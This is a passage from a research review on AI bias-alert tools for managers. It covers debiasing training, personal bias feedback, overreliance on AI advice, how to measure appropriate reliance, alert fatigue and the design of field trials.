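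In the case, which was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, a racing team had to decide whether to compete in cold weather. One chart showed engine failures at different temperatures and seemed inconclusive. Students had to compare it with a second chart, of races without failures, to see that the engine was almost certain to fail. The payoffs favoured racing if failure seemed unlikely, so anyone who looked mainly for evidence in favour of racing would probably race.

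In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 72.2% of the 108 students who took the case before any training decided to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had already trained. The difference is 13.4 percentage points (95% interval about 2 to 24). The article originally described trained students as 29% less likely to race, but the journal's abstract now gives 19%, which matches these percentages.

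The effect did not clearly fade over time. Among students who had trained 11 days earlier, 56.8% raced, compared with 63.2% of those who had trained about six or seven weeks earlier. This difference could easily be due to chance, since the second group had only 57 people.

The study's main weakness is that students chose their own training dates. Those who trained early may have been keener or more careful, and they did score slightly higher on a test of reflective thinking. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for those scores and for grades, and the effect remained. It also appeared among the 94 students who trained within three days before or after the case: 48.0% of those already trained chose to race, compared with 72.7% of those not yet trained. These checks make self-selection a less likely explanation but can't rule it out as randomisation would.

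The right answer in the case was also to withdraw, so training that made students more cautious generally would have produced the same result. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, although differences in confidence did not explain the effect. The test would have been stronger with an additional case in which racing was the better choice.

An alert has an advantage over this kind of training because it arrives when the person needs it. The students had to recognise without a prompt that a racing problem called for something they had learned in a detective game. But they had practised for at least 80 minutes, and most still chose to race, whereas an alert may get a few seconds of a manager's attention.

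### Showing people their own bias

Training mostly covers biases in general, while an alert is about the person who receives it. *Revealing Stereotypes* (Alesina, Carlana and colleagues, 2024) tested personal feedback with Italian teachers, using actual school grades.

The teachers took an Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair immigrant and native names with good and bad qualities. Someone who is slower to pair immigrant names with words like "smart" gets a higher score for negative stereotypes. The experiment covered 533 teachers in 65 schools. In a random half of the schools, the researchers offered teachers their results just before the teachers decided end-of-semester grades in January 2017, while teachers in the other half could get them only afterwards. More than 80% accepted the offer.

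Early feedback reduced the grade gap between native and immigrant students by 0.35 points on a scale from 3 to 10, because teachers gave immigrants about 0.2 points more and natives about 0.15 points less. The share of immigrant students who failed fell by about six percentage points. The teachers didn't know that the researchers could see the grades, so they are unlikely to have changed their grading to please the researchers.

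It is less clear whether the new grades were fairer, because students took no blindly marked test in January against which Alesina and colleagues could compare them. In end-of-year data from earlier years, immigrants received only about 0.10 to 0.14 points less than natives with the same test scores. Teachers grade more leniently at the end of the year, so this gap is not directly comparable with the effect on January grades. When the researchers converted the effect to end-of-year grades, it was still 0.23 points, which is larger than the earlier gap and suggests that some teachers may have overcorrected.

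A second experiment compared personal feedback with a general warning. All 179 teachers received a message about implicit bias in society, and 91 of them, chosen at random, also received their own test result. About three weeks later, each teacher graded ten short tests to which the researchers had randomly attached immigrant or native names.

On average, showing teachers their own results made no difference to the gap. But among teachers with strong stereotypes, those who received only the general message still gave immigrant names lower grades than other teachers did, while those who also saw their own result raised the grades they gave to immigrant names. The change came mainly from teachers who had expected a better result. This supports the idea behind bias alerts, that people respond to information about themselves even when a general warning does not change their behaviour.

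Teachers with no measured stereotypes matter too, because they resemble managers whose decisions are sound. The estimates suggest that when these teachers received only the general message, they graded answers under immigrant names 0.42 points higher than answers of the same quality under other names. Those who also received their own result graded the two groups about equally. Every group received a message, so the general warning may not have caused the difference. But a warning sent to everyone could plausibly lead unbiased people to correct an error they are not making, and a false alert could do the same.

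The best-known field evidence comes from professional basketball. A 2007 study found that referees in the National Basketball Association favoured players of their own race when calling fouls. The study received wide media coverage in May 2007. *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (Pope, Price and Wolfers, 2018) examined later games and found that the bias continued in the years between the original data and the coverage, then disappeared. A 2012 conference summary by Pope and colleagues reports that it remained absent for the following four years.

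This is a before-and-after study with no control group, because nobody could randomly assign referees to avoid the news. In a 2013 draft, Pope and colleagues called a change in the referees' decisions the most likely explanation. The published abstract of *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* is more cautious and lists several possible mechanisms, including changes in how players behaved.

The teachers and referees learned about a pattern of bias, from a test or from years of games, and could then adjust many later decisions. This feedback is closer to an error-history tool than to the alerts from ABI, which objects to one decision at a time. The referees were also under national scrutiny. A private message on a manager's screen creates much less pressure, so it probably wouldn't have the same effect.

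### What remains when the help ends

BIT also tested whether any effects of the AI carried over, by giving everyone two more problems without AI after the moral dilemmas. In one, they chose a gym membership, with or without a decoy option. In the other, they said how likely they were to go to a film after reading terrible reviews of it, when they either had or had not already bought a non-refundable ticket. The decoy and sunk-cost effects did not differ significantly in size between the four groups.

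People who had received good advice about the hotel room a few minutes earlier showed no clear sign of applying it to the cinema ticket. They may have taken Pip's answer without learning the principle behind it. Fortunately, the bad advice about decoys does not seem to have carried over to the gym problem either.

If the benefit doesn't carry over to decisions made without the tool, that may not matter much to a company that always has it switched on, but it matters if managers also make decisions in meetings or on the phone, where the tool isn't running.

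A smaller study gives more reason to think that people retain something from AI advice, but its design makes this weak evidence. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI*, asked 31 people to rate the credibility of nine social media posts about climate change, from −5 to +5. Participants rated the first three posts alone, the next three with advice from ChatGPT and Gemini, and the last three alone. The average rating fell from −1.20 to −2.29 with the AI, then rose slightly to −1.98 without it, which was still significantly lower than at the start. Participants also referred to evidence more often in their written reasons at the end than at the start.

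The study had no control group, so people may have become more suspicious just from judging posts for a while. Every post also combined a genuine scientific map with a misleading headline, so a lower rating was always better, and people who had learned to distrust everything would have looked the same as people who had learned to judge evidence. The researchers recognise this and do not treat greater scepticism as better judgement.

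Including some accurate posts would show whether people have become better at spotting misleading posts or just more suspicious of all posts. Suppose people rate misleading posts at −1 and accurate ones at +2 before using the AI. If the ratings afterwards are −2 and +1, people are more suspicious of both kinds but no better at telling them apart. If the ratings are −2 and +2, people have become better at telling them apart.

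The strongest signs of lasting benefit come from the detective games. Balla and Setzer's students also improved on new questions after seeing their own errors, but over a much shorter period. In both cases people made judgements, found out how far off they were and tried again, whereas BIT's participants never learned whether their answers were right. Personal feedback and practice may therefore make an effect last. The comparison between game and video supports this, but the game was also longer and more interactive, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. A trial of bias alerts could test the idea by giving a random half of the people who receive alerts a few practice decisions with feedback, then measuring everyone on new problems a month after the tool is removed.

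## How can overreliance on bias alerts be measured and reduced?

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much and discount evidence that it is wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation and later in hospitals. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into commission errors, where people follow wrong advice, and omission errors, where they fail to act because the system did not prompt them.

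A commission error is abandoning a sound decision because of a false alert. Suppose the delayed project in the ABI problem has a 70% chance of total loss, so that continuing is the better choice. A manager recommends continuing, the tool flags her recommendation as biased, and she cancels the project. An omission error is missing a bias because no alert came. For example, a manager has doubts about a project but stops thinking about them when she sees no alert. Both errors are forms of overreliance, whereas underreliance is ignoring the tool when it is right.

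### Why agreement with alerts proves little

A supplier can easily count how often users accept alerts, but the count doesn't show whether they were right to. For example, the tool that raised 160 correct and 160 false alerts on 1,000 decisions might be used at two companies. Managers at the first follow 112 of the correct alerts and 112 of the false ones, while managers at the second follow 144 correct alerts and 80 false ones. Both companies follow 70% of alerts (224 of 320), but the first gains nothing overall, while the second ends up with 64 more sound decisions.

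In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and argue that how much people say they trust an AI system does not show whether they rely on it appropriately. Someone may trust a system just because it tends to agree with them, and someone else may distrust it but have to use it. Raees and Papangelis favour defining appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Testers can measure this only if they know which advice was correct.

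### Planting false alerts and missed biases

The simplest way to know whether an alert is correct is to construct the cases. Suppose participants make recommendations on eight invented projects, where the figures favour cancelling four and continuing the other four. After each recommendation, the software randomly shows a bias alert or nothing, regardless of what was recommended, and the participant can then change their mind. The tester can calculate which option has the higher expected value, and so knows whether each alert was warranted and whether one was needed when none appeared.

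| | Alert appears | No alert appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation goes against the standard | Correct alert: does the person change it? | Missed bias: does the person still find the mistake? |
| Recommendation is sound | False alert: does the person keep it? | Correct silence: does the person keep it? |

The cases without alerts serve as the control, so the tester should subtract their rate of changes from the rate with alerts.

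To measure how the absence of an alert affects people, the tester also needs a group who work without the tool. Suppose that group corrects 25% of its biased recommendations on a second look, but people who are used to getting alerts correct only 10% when none appears. With that difference of 15 percentage points, about six of the 40 biased decisions missed by the tool in the example would stay uncorrected because managers took the absence of an alert as approval.

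Planted errors have to be believable. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a mammogram study in which researchers changed 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, making them wrong but not obviously so, and did not tell the six radiologists. A tester of bias alerts could copy false alerts that the tool has actually produced, such as one on a memo that mentions past spending only to dismiss it. The share of false alerts should also be close to the tool's real share, because people who notice that most alerts are wrong will stop following them.

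Participants should know beforehand that some alerts will be wrong, although knowing this may make them more careful than ordinary users. Nobody should plant a false alert on a live decision unless the software reveals it before the decision takes effect.

### Four numbers to report

A tester should report how often people follow correct alerts, how often they follow false ones, the difference between the two rates, and the change in the number of sound decisions. The table applies different rates to the 160 correct and 160 false alerts, counting only changes that the alerts caused.

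| Follow correct alerts | Follow false alerts | Difference | Decisions repaired | Decisions spoiled | Net change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 70% | 0 points | 112 | 112 | 0 |
| 70% | 20% | 50 points | 112 | 32 | +80 |
| 90% | 50% | 40 points | 144 | 80 | +64 |
| 30% | 5% | 25 points | 48 | 8 | +40 |

The difference measures how well people tell correct alerts from false ones. A difference of zero means that they follow both kinds at the same rate, here 70%. The last row shows underreliance, where managers rarely follow false alerts but also fail to follow most correct ones.

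Alerts may not improve decisions overall, even if managers follow correct alerts much more often than false ones. If 50 of the 1,000 decisions were biased, the tool might give 40 correct alerts and 190 false ones. Managers who followed 70% of the correct alerts and 20% of the false ones would then repair 28 decisions and spoil 38.

Counting repaired and spoiled decisions can also mislead, because some mistakes cost more than others. In the ABI problem, cancelling saves R$25,000 on average when the chance of loss is 90%, but costs R$12,500 when it is 75%. If those figures were typical, the 28 repaired decisions would save R$700,000 and the 38 spoiled ones would cost R$475,000, so the company would still gain R$225,000 overall.

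Comparing the two rates can also show when people handle more cases correctly only because they follow more advice. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), AI advice was correct 75% of the time. With one version of the interface, people followed 67.8% of the correct advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% and 64.6%. The share of cases they handled correctly rose from about 62% to 67%, but the difference between the rates barely changed (12 points against 13). People did better because they followed more advice and most of it was right. If they had followed advice at the same rates but half of it had been wrong, like the alerts in the example, they would have handled about 56% of cases correctly with either version.

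### How readily do people follow wrong AI answers?

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people, planting wrong answers in an AI assistant. Participants solved seven puzzles like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

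People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the AI solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. That is a gain of 25 points and a loss of 14 (the abstract gives the loss as 15). People consulted the AI on only slightly more than half of the puzzles. If access made no difference on the rest, consulting the AI raised the share solved by about 46 points when it was right and lowered it by about 27 when it was wrong.

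When people consulted the AI, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, a difference of only 13 points. The 79.8% overstates the AI's influence because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. The comparison with people who worked alone avoids this problem and still shows clear harm.

Access to the AI also raised people's average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not clearly fall as they saw more wrong answers, so a company can't rely on its managers to feel less confident when they follow a bad alert.

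Training doesn't fully prevent overreliance. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients after a 20-hour course on AI. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, and those who got suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who got error-free ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

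Biased AI advice can sway business decisions. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose between job candidates. They showed little bias without AI, but followed severely biased AI recommendations about 90% of the time.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025, since published in the *Harvard Data Science Review*), Beck, Eckman and colleagues gave 2,784 people a task closer to reviewing alerts. Participants saw tables from company emissions reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to accept the figure or mark it as wrong. The researchers had written these figures themselves, basing the errors on ones made by real language models.

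People caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. A false bias alert is probably more like this last kind, because a manager needs to understand the standard behind it to have a good reason to reject it.

People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more of the correct suggestions. Their scepticism improved accuracy because four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong. With a tool that was usually right, the same attitude could lower accuracy, so the finding is not a good reason for companies to recruit sceptics.

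### What carries over to bias alerts

These experiments tested answers and recommendations, not bias alerts. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a puzzle may not have an answer yet, whereas an alert tells people that a choice they have already made looks wrong. People tend to stick to their choices, as nearly all the flagged ABI participants did, so 80% seems much too high an estimate of how often people would follow false alerts.

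In an experiment reported in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026), 162 people with self-reported medical training or experience answered medical exam questions, read an AI analysis of each question, and could then revise their answers. When a person was wrong and the model was right, the person switched to the correct answer 36.4% of the time. When the person was right and the model was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer 10.3% of the time. These cases resemble correct and false bias alerts, because the AI contradicts a choice the person has already made.

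At those rates, managers would fix about 58 decisions and spoil about 16 in the example with 160 alerts of each kind. Not all of those changes would be due to the AI. Even when the model was right, 5.6% of people who had started with the correct answer abandoned it, so some may have changed their answer just because they reconsidered it.

Underreliance can be more common than overreliance. In a quiz game described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams failed to use correct AI help on 3.9% of opportunities, while wrong AI answers misled them on 1.7% of the questions they had initially got right. We don't know which error is more common with bias alerts, so a tester who looks only for overreliance could miss cases where people ignore correct alerts.

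What does carry over is the method of planting errors, and the warning that people are often poor at telling good advice from bad.

### Deciding first and giving reasons

One well-known way to reduce overreliance is to have people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting people so that they can't accept advice automatically. ABI already has this protection because it responds only after the person has chosen. A tool that predicts a biased choice and intervenes beforehand lacks it.

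The evidence on cognitive forcing is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier research in which cognitive forcing reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. But three cognitive forcing measures failed in a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the measures that reduced overreliance most in earlier work were also often those users found frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

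People who record a recommendation before seeing any bias alerts may feel bound to defend it against a correct alert. They may also still take the absence of an alert as a sign that their reasoning is sound. A company could ask managers to write down the weakest point in their reasoning before the tool responds, so that they look for a problem themselves whether or not an alert appears. This seems sensible, but nobody appears to have tested it with bias alerts.

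Requiring a reason can backfire if it makes one response more work than the other. Beck and colleagues required a randomly chosen half of their participants to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. Those participants rejected fewer suggestions, so they let more errors through but also replaced fewer correct figures with wrong ones. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. The extra work did not make people better at judging when to disagree with the AI.

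Managers will probably accept more false alerts if they can accept an alert with one click but have to justify dismissing it, and dismiss more correct ones if changing the recommendation means redoing a form. The fairest arrangement is to ask for a one-sentence reason whether they accept or dismiss the alert.

Having users pick a reason from a menu is quicker, but the tester learns little from it. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors had to pick a reason whenever they overrode an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. They still overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts, most often saying they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss it with the patient. Any of these may have been a good reason, or the doctor may have picked it just to close the window quickly.

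### Explanations and stated uncertainty

Explanations do not reliably reduce overreliance on AI advice, and they can make wrong advice more convincing. *AI Watchdog* cites five earlier studies with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. In the more recent *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians often failed to improve, or did worse, after a language model gave them a biased answer, and seeing the model's reasoning did not reduce this effect.

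Some bias alerts are quick to check. ABI, for instance, could show its expected-value calculation. A manager who has good evidence that the chance of loss is 75% could then redo the calculation in seconds and reject the alert. An alert such as "You seem attached to the money already spent" gives her nothing to check. An alert from a language model should at least include the words that triggered it and a fact that would make it wrong. The manager also needs to judge any recommendation separately from the alert, because in BIT's magazine problem the AI correctly identified the decoy and then gave advice that increased its effect.

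Warning people that the AI can be wrong may reduce overreliance. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in a medical setting and found that such warnings reduced the effect of a biased AI on people's decisions. A general warning could also make people ignore correct alerts, so a tester should check how often people follow correct and incorrect alerts before recommending a warning.

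A label on each alert could do more than a general warning if the tool can separate its stronger alerts from its weaker ones. Suppose it marks 200 of the 320 alerts as "likely", of which 140 are correct, and 120 as "doubtful", of which 20 are correct. Managers who can't judge the alerts themselves might follow 70% of the likely ones and 20% of the doubtful ones. They would repair 102 decisions and spoil 62, a net gain of 40. Following 70% of all alerts would produce no net gain. The labels have to be accurate, which the tester can check by counting how many alerts with each label are correct.

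Agreement between two models is a riskier signal of certainty. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams switched to the correct answer 82% of the time when two AIs gave it, compared with 68% on average. But when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, the share of teams that abandoned a correct one rose above 10%. Two models with similar training may well make the same mistakes, so a company should measure how often they do before showing managers a second model's opinion.

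### Paying for accuracy and showing people their mistakes

The best evidence for any remedy comes from Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people. About half, chosen at random, earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether their answer was right.

| | Neither incentives nor feedback | Incentives and feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
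| Followed correct AI answers | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong AI answers | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Difference | 7.6 points | 34.5 points |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy on a puzzle without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People given incentives and feedback followed more of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones. They had therefore become better at telling the two apart, which is much more useful than a general rise or fall in trust.

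In the last two rows, people did about 12 points worse with a wrong AI than alone when they had no incentives or feedback, and about 19 points worse when they had both. These estimates are rough because each person solved only one puzzle without AI, but there is no sign that incentives and feedback reduced the loss. They seem to have made people better at solving the puzzles in general, with or without the AI.

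The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a £0.75 bonus, without feedback, for finishing in the most accurate tenth, and the bonus had no clear effect. Feedback may therefore matter more, though the bonus was small and most people had little chance of winning it.

Companies rarely learn quickly whether a decision was right, which makes feedback hard to give. Planted practice cases solve this because the software can show straight after each one whether the alert was correct. The main drawback is that they take up managers' time. It is not yet known whether practice on invented projects improves how people handle real alerts.

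### When people stop reading the alerts

Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing alerts because too many appear or too many are irrelevant. The best evidence comes from hospital software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, combined the available studies and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of these alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

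A high override rate does not by itself show that anything is wrong. Reviewers in some of those studies judged only 3.2% of overrides inappropriate, while reviewers in others judged over 90% inappropriate. Only five of the 44 studies examined patient outcomes.

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews gave a working definition of alert fatigue. They recommend measuring fatigue as a significant and sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. An example with three rows, each again using 160 correct and 160 false alerts, shows why this is better than counting overrides.

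| | Follow correct alerts | Follow false alerts | Alerts overridden | Net change in sound decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First month | 70% | 20% | 55% | +80 |
| Sixth month, after learning | 65% | 5% | 65% | +96 |
| Sixth month, with fatigue | 50% | 20% | 65% | +48 |

If the override rate rises to 65% in the sixth month, managers may have learned to recognise false alerts, or they may have started to ignore correct ones. A company could tell the difference by planting a few correct and false alerts in practice cases every month and checking which ones managers override.

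False alerts are a likely cause of fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how they can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the alerts that matter. The usual remedy is to show fewer alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports on a medical centre where staff received 48 alerts per patient admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts, and staff then accepted a larger share of them. However, this is a before-and-after comparison at one hospital, and removing the worst alerts would tend to raise the acceptance rate by itself.

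Hospitals also vary how forcefully alerts interrupt. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that mandatory alerts at one hospital stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, compared with 54.2% for warnings and 1.0% for reminders. The hospital reserved the stronger levels for greater risks, so the format alone may not explain these gaps. Still, a bias alert that works like a quiet reminder will probably change very little. Making bias alerts mandatory would be worse, because managers would have to abandon all 160 sound decisions that the tool wrongly flags.

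A stricter threshold for raising alerts is more promising, but it makes the tool miss more biased decisions. Suppose the tool now flags 60% of biased decisions and 5% of sound ones, giving 120 correct alerts and 40 false ones. If managers follow 70% of the correct alerts and 20% of the false ones, they repair 84 decisions and spoil 8. The net gain is 76, almost the same as the original 80, with half as many interruptions.

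But the number of biased decisions that the tool misses doubles from 40 to 80. If the lack of an alert stops managers from correcting 15% of those, it prevents 12 corrections instead of six. The stricter tool's gain then falls to 64, compared with 74 for the original. Managers would have to follow at least 79% of the correct alerts, up from 70%, for the stricter setting to produce the larger gain.

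## What changes when the tool is used inside a real organisation?

In the ABI problem, the employee has two options, exact probabilities and one goal, and decides alone. Real delayed projects are rarely like this. Nobody gives the manager a probability such as the 90%. The company might also be able to sell the half-finished product or finish a smaller version, and either could be better than both cancelling and continuing. An alert that compares only cancelling and continuing may then move the manager from the worst option to the second worst.

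Goals also conflict. Continuing a project may lose money on average but keep engineers whom the company needs next year. A committee often makes the decision, so it is unclear whose bias an alert describes. Five members can vote to continue for five different reasons, only one of which is the money already spent.

A decision's result may take years to arrive, or never arrive. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have come back to court. Calling a release a mistake also means weighing its risks against the harm of detention, and the judge may have information that an algorithm lacks.

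When a company cancels a project, it never learns how the project would have ended. If a tool leads managers to cancel more projects, it also removes the evidence that would show whether they were right.

### Why one outcome misleads, and what to record

Suppose Ana approves a product with a 70% chance of earning R$1 million and a 30% chance of losing R$500,000. Bruno approves one with the same possible gain and loss, but only a 20% chance of success. On average, Ana's product would earn R$550,000 and Bruno's would lose R$200,000.

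There is still a 6% chance that Ana's product fails and Bruno's succeeds, in which case a company that judges by results will promote the wrong person. There is a 38% chance that both succeed or both fail, in which case the company can't tell from the results who chose better. Comparing one outcome from each person therefore ranks the two decisions correctly only 56% of the time.

The company learns more from what people knew and did when they decided.

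| What to record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Options considered | Whether teams look beyond the first two | People can list options that nobody takes seriously |
| Forecasts, with probabilities and dates | Whether confidence matches results | Teams may forecast only easy things |
| Reasons, in the team's own words | Whether money already spent counted as a reason | People learn which reasons not to write down |
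| Reversals | Whether alerts change decisions, and whether the changes last | A team can abandon a sound decision |
| Time taken | What the alerts cost in delay | A faster decision may be a careless one |

Forecasts are probably the most useful thing to record, because many of them resolve within months. Suppose a team gives each of 50 project milestones an 80% chance of being on time. If it meets 30 of them instead of the expected 40, it was overconfident by 20 points. The company learns this long before the product reaches the market. The software should lock each forecast when the team makes the decision, because people remember their forecasts differently once they know the result.

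### A study in three organisations

In *Exploring collaborative decision-making*, Hao, Demir and Eyers (2024) studied generative AI with 14 professionals from a Canadian food delivery company, a Chinese transport investment company and a Chinese media company. They conclude that it reduces "heuristic biases", meaning systematic errors caused by mental shortcuts.

The professionals worked in four groups of two to four people. Each group had a scenario with four open questions, such as what resources the delivery company would need to launch in Ireland. They spent 30 minutes discussing the questions without AI, 30 minutes on them with answers from ChatGPT, and a final 30 minutes combining the two. They also rated the human discussion, ChatGPT and the collaboration from 1 to 5 on several qualities.

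| Scenario | Heuristic bias, discussion without AI | Algorithmic bias, ChatGPT's first round | Algorithmic bias, ChatGPT's second round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch in Ireland | 2.44 | 3.19 | 3.69 |
| Freight logistics | 2.94 | 2.25 | 3.06 |
| Entry into the sand market | 3.31 | 2.69 | 3.13 |
| Online shopping festival | 2.13 | 3.38 | 3.63 |

The study has no rating of heuristic bias after the groups used ChatGPT. Participants' average ratings for other qualities of the collaboration, including synergy and efficiency, were between 3.5 and 4.38. Those scores suggest that they liked working with ChatGPT, but can't show that bias fell. The only bias they rated twice was ChatGPT's own, and those ratings rose in all four scenarios, perhaps because participants became more critical as they read more of its answers.

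A second rating of heuristic bias would not have helped much, because people are poor judges of their own biases and there is no standard for a good choice on open questions about a launch in Ireland. No group discussed its questions again without ChatGPT, so any improvement could have come from the extra time. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that a before-and-after design provides weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial.

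The participants' comments are more informative than the scores. One said that ChatGPT had overlooked the importance of face-to-face contact in Irish business, and another thought its transport ideas would be very hard to carry out. People with real experience of the decision can supply this kind of knowledge, which a laboratory problem leaves out.

### Why a field trial should randomise teams

A trial that gives alerts to only some members of a team can understate the benefit of the alerts, because colleagues talk to each other. Suppose 5% of people change their recommendation without alerts and 15% do with them. If the people without alerts hear about them from colleagues and their rate rises to 9%, the trial will show a benefit of 6 percentage points instead of 10. Detecting that smaller difference also takes about 457 people per group, compared with 138 for the full difference.

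Randomising whole teams largely prevents this, but the trial then needs more people. Members of a team share a boss, a budget and habits, so their decisions tend to be alike and each extra member adds less information. The number of people needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of people in a team and r measures how alike their decisions are. The same multiplier applies to several decisions by one manager.

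With teams of eight and r = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.7. The trial then needs about 235 people, or 30 teams, per group. That is more than 138, but far fewer than the 457 needed when colleagues pass on what they have learned.

Adding more teams is much better than making each team larger. At r = 0.1, even an enormous team gives no more information than ten independent people. A committee's joint decision counts as one decision, however many members vote.

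A company with few committees could randomise by meeting, with the software randomly turning alerts on or off before each investment meeting. But people may carry what they learn from alerts into meetings without them, so this design mainly shows what live alerts add for people who already know the tool.

### Introducing the tool in stages, then taking it away

Few companies have 60 similar teams, and even fewer will buy a tool and permanently withhold it from half of them. The tester can instead introduce the tool in stages, so that every team eventually gets it, and randomly choose the order. Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge design.

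Suppose independent reviewers, who don't know which teams have the tool, identify projects that the company should cancel. The tool lowers the share of these projects that teams continue by 10 percentage points, and rising interest rates lower it by another 5 points each quarter.

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wave A | 50% | 35% (tool) | 30% (tool) | 25% (tool) |
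| Wave B | 50% | 45% | 30% (tool) | 25% (tool) |
| Wave C | 50% | 45% | 40% | 25% (tool) |

Across the company, the share falls from 50% to 25%, and a supplier could credit the tool with all 25 points. Comparing teams within the same quarter gives the right answer, a drop of 10 points. In quarter 2, wave A is 10 points below the others, and in quarter 3, wave C is 10 points above them. Quarter 4 allows no such comparison, because every team has the tool by then. Real figures would be much noisier. The effect might also grow or fade with use, so the analysis should allow for how long each team has had the tool.

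To see what happens when people lose the tool, the tester could switch it off in quarter 3 for a random half of wave A, while wave C has still never used it. If the half without the tool continues 35% of the bad projects, against 40% in wave C, they have probably kept something they learned. If they continue 45%, that would suggest they had come to depend on the tool. The test would need to run for more than one quarter, because the novelty of an alert may wear off in weeks while a skill may take much longer to decline. Wave C would therefore have to wait longer for the tool.

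### When managers know that someone keeps a log

A field trial needs a log of decisions and alerts, which a superior could also use to rank managers by how biased they are. Managers have some reason to expect that use. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2025), in *AI at Work*, cite an OECD survey in which over 70% of managers said their firms used at least one automated tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate employees.

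People can reject good AI advice when an evaluator sees how often they follow it. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with AI recommendations, and offered the best of them more work at double the pay. An evaluator saw every freelancer's accuracy and, for a randomly chosen group, also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Freelancers in that group switched in 26.2% of cases and were 76.4% accurate, compared with 30.5% and 79.1% for those whose use of AI was private.

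They did this even though they knew the evaluator had instructions to judge only how accurate they would be on the same task. They mostly feared that following the AI would signal a lack of confidence in their own judgement, and the fear had some basis. When Almog later had freelancers rate one another, they penalised three extra uses of AI advice slightly more than one wrong answer. A bias alert might provoke a stronger reaction, because following it means admitting a mistake as well as accepting help.

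Managers can also avoid alerts by choosing whatever doesn't trigger them. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, asked 950 managers in a public administration about defensive decisions, in which people protect themselves by passing over the option they think is best for the organisation. On average, 2.5 of each manager's ten most important decisions in the past year were defensive. According to the Max Planck Society, about 80% of the managers reported at least one. With the ABI tool, the defensive choice would be to cancel, because its rule never flags a person who cancels. If managers start cancelling good projects, the number of alerts will fall and the tool will seem to be working.

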